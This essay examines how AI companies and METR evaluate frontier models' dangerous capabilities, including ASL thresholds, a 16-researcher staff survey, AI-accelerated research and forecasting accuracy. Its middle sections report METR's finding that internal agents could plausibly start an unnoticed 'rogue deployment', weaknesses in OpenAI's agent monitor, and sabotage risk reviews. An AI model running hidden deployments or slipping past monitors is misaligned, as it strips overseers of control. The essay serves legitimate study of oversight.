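In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of measures against theft of the model's weights and against its use for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for ASL-3, but it could not clearly rule that out, though it had done so for earlier models. It did rule out the need for ASL-4. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released on the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

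Outsiders had trouble checking such verdicts. Stein-Perlman (2025) argues in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that Anthropic placed Sonnet 4 below its "thresholds of concern" for biological weapons but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant or which tests the decision was based on. OpenAI's model o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the other. OpenAI still judged it to be just short of "high" risk, without saying what result would have changed that judgement. Google DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no human scores for comparison.

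Stein-Perlman also found signs of poor elicitation. On part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, although METR had already obtained 0.51 with the older Sonnet 3.6. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. After Meta reported weak results on some cyberattack tests, other researchers raised the success rate on one set from 5% to 100%. Meta was right that its model wasn't dangerous, but its test couldn't support that conclusion.

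One reader replied that developers were right to set their thresholds very high. Existing tests didn't require a model to remember things over long periods or keep learning, so a high score was weak evidence that a model could do real harm. This is a fair defence of releasing a model that does well on a test, but the developer then needs some other reason to think the model lacks the ability to do real harm. Stein-Perlman complained that the reports rarely gave one. The same reader couldn't see why Anthropic had treated Opus 4 as possibly dangerous and Sonnet 4 as safe.

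### A survey of 16 researchers

By early 2026, Anthropic's tests had stopped providing reassurance about its models' ability to do AI research. Developers publish a system card with each major model to describe how they tested it. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in *The Memo* (2026), Anthropic concedes that the model had saturated most of its automated tests in this area. In one test, an experimental scaffold helped the model make code run 427 times as fast. Anthropic had associated a 300-fold improvement with about 40 hours of expert work.

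Anthropic's ASL-4 threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic asked 16 staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. It reported that none believed the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the survey couldn't support much confidence. The most reassuring answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people surveyed had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen that answer. METR suggested adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people write in any percentage.

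Five of the 16 had initially given a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic at first counted that person as a "no". METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, though it received only summaries of the conversations. However, anyone who had chosen "unlikely" by mistake got no prompt to reconsider. Anthropic also told respondents at the start of the survey that it was a main input to the decision on ASL-4, and one heading referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see".

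METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of science. Much of this evidence didn't exist when Anthropic released the model, so although it supports Anthropic's conclusion, it couldn't have justified the decision at the time. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz likewise thought that the release was correct but that the process behind it was breaking down.

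Staff who use a model every day know things that a saturated test can't show. Anthropic gave METR examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 made, along with data on how staff used it, and METR counted this as meaningful evidence that the risk was lower. A description of what went wrong can be more useful than a vote, because another expert can judge whether the mistake would be easy to fix.

People are bad at estimating how much more productive AI makes them. Anthropic's staff estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any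 group, perhaps because they remembered the trial.

Repeating the trial has become difficult. Programmers must do some randomly chosen tasks without AI, and 30 to 50% of them told METR (2026) that they held back tasks they didn't want to do that way. The trial therefore often misses the tasks on which AI helps most and probably underestimates the gain. This makes it harder to use the trial to correct self-reports, which may overestimate AI's help.

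### Judging the newest models

Developers have since shown outsiders more of their reasoning. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* examined the company's argument that Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports, and the one from August 2026 is 186 pages long. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of these reports, credits Anthropic with disclosing alarming information it could have kept private.

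Anthropic still rates the risk from automated research as "low" in its August 2026 risk report. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company is noticeably less confident in that rating than before because the best task-based tests have saturated. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" after several cybersecurity incidents. The company also had an internal model that appeared more powerful than any it had released. Employees may already be using a company's most capable models, so a decision about public release doesn't cover everything those models might do.

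METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its study of the most capable of these internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents keeps running without humans knowing. "Plausibly" again means that METR couldn't rule the ability out.

When a developer can't show that a model lacks an ability, the case for safety depends on the developer's safeguards. In July 2025, OpenAI took the precaution of treating its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, much as Anthropic had done with Opus 4. But safeguards can fail unnoticed. The August risk report disclosed a gap in Anthropic's misuse filters that had lasted 11 months. METR and Redwood Research also found weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates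 Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR hasn't verified this.

### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

Ruling out full automation of a researcher's job doesn't rule out a large effect on the pace of research. As METR pointed out, AI could run all the experiments while people merely chose the direction. Anthropic's current policy therefore has a threshold for acceleration, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model crosses it if Anthropic observes or expects two things:

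- Overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
- The cause is plausibly AI's own contribution, and not growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

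METR's full assessment, published in November, took 11 weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It drew on about 15 interviews and internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

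Inside access mattered for this estimate. Mowshowitz notes that the scores of public models alone could reflect a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress. Adding internal models, dated by when employees received them, makes that explanation much less likely. METR also had enough data to be confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

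The assessment still doesn't settle whether the models have crossed the threshold, because the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes two. When METR included models from other companies, its estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks it already has.

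Cotra also works out how much faster researchers would have to be for overall progress to double. Some progress comes from larger training runs and some from better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve at more than twice the old rate. For example, if algorithms normally supply half of all progress, they must improve three times as fast, since 0.5 + (0.5 × 3) = 2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement is proportional to

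√(labour × computing power for experiments)

so tripling the rate with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. The two figures are close, but one depends on a very simple model and the other on self-reports, so the agreement is only mild support for either.

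The same calculation shows why a productivity survey can mislead in the other direction. If AI doubles researchers' output, algorithms improve about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress is only about 1.2 times as fast. A company could therefore be well below the threshold even if its staff correctly say that AI has doubled their output.

METR's independence has limits. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment from AI companies and relies on donations. It does accept free use of the companies' models. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access if it criticises a company's redactions. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how the company divides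 computing power between safety and capabilities.

The terms have improved in one respect. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of the February risk report. For the November assessment, it could only remove confidential information, and METR could disclose the removals. In October, six METR employees began working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) quotes Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that repeatable tests matter as well as access. Because of Anthropic's redactions, no second team can yet repeat the November assessment from the published version.

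### How well experts have forecast

Experts' forecasts are easier to trust if their earlier ones came true. On 14 January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 by December. Cotra's median was higher than the trend because progress seemed to have sped up.

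In February, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. By 5 March, Cotra considered the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that agents would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. In November, METR's figure for public models was up to 27 hours.

The November figure is close to Cotra's January forecast and further from the March correction, but it neither confirms the first nor refutes the second, because it comes from a new and harder set of tasks. Cotra was predicting results on tasks like those in METR's old suite. A model could have a horizon of 27 hours on the new tasks and well over 100 on the old kind. Even at the old rate of doubling every seven months, a horizon of 12 hours in February would grow to about 32 hours by December, and at METR's newer rate it would reach about 82.

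The size of the revision is more informative. Suppose the January forecast gave a 5% chance to a horizon above 100 hours. If that probability was well judged, later evidence should have raised it to 50% or more at most one time in ten. Cotra's probability rose above 50% within eight weeks, mostly because of one model. This could have been bad luck, but more likely the original range was too narrow.

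Other experts erred in the same direction. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, who led the experiments with password-locked models, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. These experts had unusually good information, but they also read one another's work, and Greenblatt helped with the modelling in Cotra's November essay. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be.

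The correction for similar test questions also applies to people. If the errors of 16 experts have a correlation of 0.5, their average is only about as reliable as the average of two independent experts. Anthropic's 16 researchers shared an employer, tools and probably many assumptions about what the next model would do, so surveying more colleagues would have helped less than surveying a few qualified outsiders.

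### Staff, experts and the public

In two surveys that Anthropic published in October 2026, 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about how fast it would improve.

Anthropic's staff may be right because they see unreleased models before anyone else. But people who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply to AI companies, and those who stay may benefit financially if investors share their expectations. The survey can't separate these explanations.

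Financial interest can push estimates up or down. Employees who predict great discoveries make their company look valuable, but if they decide that a new model has crossed a safety threshold, they may delay its release. They could therefore have reason to overstate what AI will do by 2030 and understate what their newest model can do.

A panel polled by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 gave much later dates, but for the much harder milestone of AI outperforming 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The panel and Anthropic's staff could both be right, because an AI system with uneven abilities could make a Nobel-level discovery in 2030 and still be worse than a good lawyer or teacher for years afterwards.

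The panel answered before METR reported the acceleration at Anthropic, and some members might now give earlier dates. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years, which is weak evidence of their accuracy over two decades. Anthropic's staff will be able to check their prediction by 2030, if people can agree on which discoveries deserve a Nobel prize and how much of the work the AI did.
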